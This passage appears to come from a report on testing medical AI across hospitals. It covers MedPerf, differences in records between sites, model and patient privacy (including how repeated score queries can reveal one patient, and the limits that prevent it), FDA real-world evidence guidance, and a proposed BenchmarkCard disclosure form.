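The people who design each MedPerf benchmark have to write the software that prepares the data. *Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026) notes that the platform has no complete system for translating one hospital's formats and terms into another's.

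Free text differs between sources, even though language models can read it in any layout. *Toward Federated Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026), a study of training across institutions, used several collections of clinical notes. The notes from MIMIC-III were much longer than the others and mentioned nearly twice as many drugs as those in one other collection. Another collection lacked the normal ranges for laboratory results. A model could therefore score differently on two collections without being better or worse at the task.

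*Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (2026) notes that extra training at a new hospital can prevent some of the usual drop in performance there. The organisers of a federated test therefore have to decide whether hospitals may adjust a model before scoring it. Adjustment changes what the score measures, from how the product works on arrival to how well it could work at a hospital with the staff to tune it.

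### Protecting the model and the patients

A developer who sends a model to 32 hospitals gives each of them a chance to copy it. In 2023 MedPerf's protection for models was still under development. Contracts can forbid copying, and a model could run in a locked area, available on some processors, that even the computer's owner can't read. Karargyris and colleagues also proposed a container that contacts a hosted model instead of holding a copy. The developer then keeps the model, but the patient's data leave the hospital, so the hospital needs a contract with the host that satisfies HIPAA or the GDPR.

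Sharing a model for testing can also expose private information, because someone who has a copy can sometimes reconstruct parts of the records it learned from. MedPerf leaves it to the model's owner to prevent this.

Scores alone can reveal something about a patient if a tester can request enough of them. Suppose a hospital reports exact error counts for programs that predict death, and the test set includes the mayor, a 91-year-old woman with a pacemaker. A dishonest tester submits one program that predicts survival for everybody, then a second that differs only in predicting death for 91-year-old women with pacemakers. If the mayor is the only patient who fits that description, the second program will make one fewer error than the first if she died and one more if she lived.

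The hospital can prevent this by rounding its scores, adding a little random noise to them, inspecting the code or limiting submissions. EHR DREAM, for example, limited each team to nine successful submissions in its practice rounds.

Limits on submissions also make the test results more reliable. Suppose a developer tries 100 versions of a model on the same 1,000 patients, and every version has a true error rate of 10%. If their errors are unrelated, the best version will have a measured error rate of about 7.6% through luck alone. A final test on new patients removes this advantage.

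The EHR DREAM scores fell for at least one other reason. When the organisers mixed the old and new records and split them again, the former leader did well, which points to changes in the records during 2019 more than to lucky practice scores.

### Errors that outsiders can't inspect

Developers can learn from a score that a model failed, but not why. In the EHR DREAM data, a code for prostate cancer appeared for 19.5% of patients with a recorded condition in 2018 and for 1.5% in 2019. Such a large drop almost certainly reflects a change in how staff recorded the disease. A team that had built its model around that code would have seen only a lower AUROC, because the organisers returned nothing else.

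Mistakes in the answer key, such as a chart labelled with the wrong diagnosis, are just as hard for outsiders to find.

The hospital can ask its own clinicians to review a random sample of errors and publish the reasons in general terms. For hospital C, they might find that 30 of 50 errors came from temperatures in the wrong unit, 12 from wrong labels and 8 from the model. The developer could then fix the unit problem without seeing any charts. The hospital could also let an independent reviewer inspect the records inside a secure environment. Both options take staff time, and a hospital that has bought the tool may not want to publicise the errors.

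### What the FDA accepts

Tests that release only summary results are of limited use to a developer if regulators insist on seeing every patient's record. The FDA used to insist on this for real-world evidence, which comes from data that hospitals, insurers and others collect routinely. In December 2025 it announced that it would no longer always require identifiable data on individual patients, and that its reviewers would judge the strength of such evidence case by case.

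The FDA's non-binding guidance, *Use of Real-World Evidence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making for Medical Devices* (2025), gives the details and is more cautious than the announcement. Under the guidance, developers should still try to obtain data on each patient. If they can't, they should name the organisations that have access, consider whether those organisations could send the data directly to the FDA, and explain how not having it affects the evidence. But the absence of patient-level data "does not preclude FDA's evaluation".

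Suppose a company has results from 20 hospitals for software that detects brain bleeds, but the hospitals refuse to release the scans. The company can now submit the 20 sets of results to the FDA with an explanation. The FDA may still find the results too weak, for instance if nobody can show how the hospitals chose and labelled their patients.

The guidance also covers several weaknesses of de-identified test sets. Developers should describe any changes made to the data for privacy. The data should reflect current medical practice, which is hard to show if the dates have been changed. The patients should also represent the Americans who will use the device, so a company with results from Kenya and South Korea would have to explain why those results apply in the United States. The FDA lists continued monitoring of AI devices as a possible use of real-world data.

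The FDA says more than 250 device authorisations since 2016 had already included real-world evidence, though that figure covers devices of every kind. The guidance leaves privacy law unchanged, so a hospital still needs a lawful way to run the test.

### What a benchmark should disclose

Whichever design testers choose, readers need to know what the records contained. Raman and colleagues propose a standard form called a BenchmarkCard. In one half, the benchmark's designers state what the test is for, who wrote the cases, whether each case contains all the necessary information, whether the model gets one message or a whole conversation, who makes the final decision and what outcome counts. Anyone considering using a model then fills in the other half, noting whether each answer holds in their own setting.

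For the trial in which members of the public consulted chatbots, the designers would record in their half that doctors wrote complete cases and that the model's answer was final. A health service planning a public chatbot would write "no" beside both, because neither would apply to its users. It would then know before launch that the models had scored highly under very different conditions.

Raman and colleagues' example questions concern conversations and decisions, not the effects of privacy rules. Five more entries would cover most of those effects. The example is a hypothetical sepsis benchmark built from three hospitals' records.

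| Entry | Example | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal route | Expert Determination, for approved users only | See who can repeat the test |
| Excluded groups | 8% of sepsis patients: 5% opted out, 3% had records under addiction privacy rules | Calculate the best and worst possible error rates |
| Altered fields | Ages over 89 merged; dates shifted; clinic names replaced in notes | Avoid conclusions that depend on those details |
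| Period of care | January 2022 to December 2024, with the quarter of each admission | Check whether the cases predate a change in treatment or software |
| Permitted models | Models on local computers, and hosted models that retain no data | See whether the top score could have come from the best available model |

Where they can, the designers should measure how removing names and other identifiers changes the records. For example, they could report that their software also deleted 0.3% of ordinary words, and that doctors found a third of the deleted words in a sample clinically relevant. This is more useful than reporting only that names were removed. If they still have the original records, they can run one model on both versions and publish the difference in its results.

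They should also give each hospital's results (with ranges or rounded percentages for very small groups), the number of hospitals that withheld results, and the number of attempts each developer had.

None of these entries would require access to a patient's chart, and the designers will already know most of the answers. It is less certain that buyers would read the forms. ONC abolished the US model card partly because clinicians rarely opened it, and Raman and colleagues have not yet tested whether BenchmarkCards improve decisions. They suggest that conferences require a card with every new benchmark, which would at least put the information in front of reviewers.
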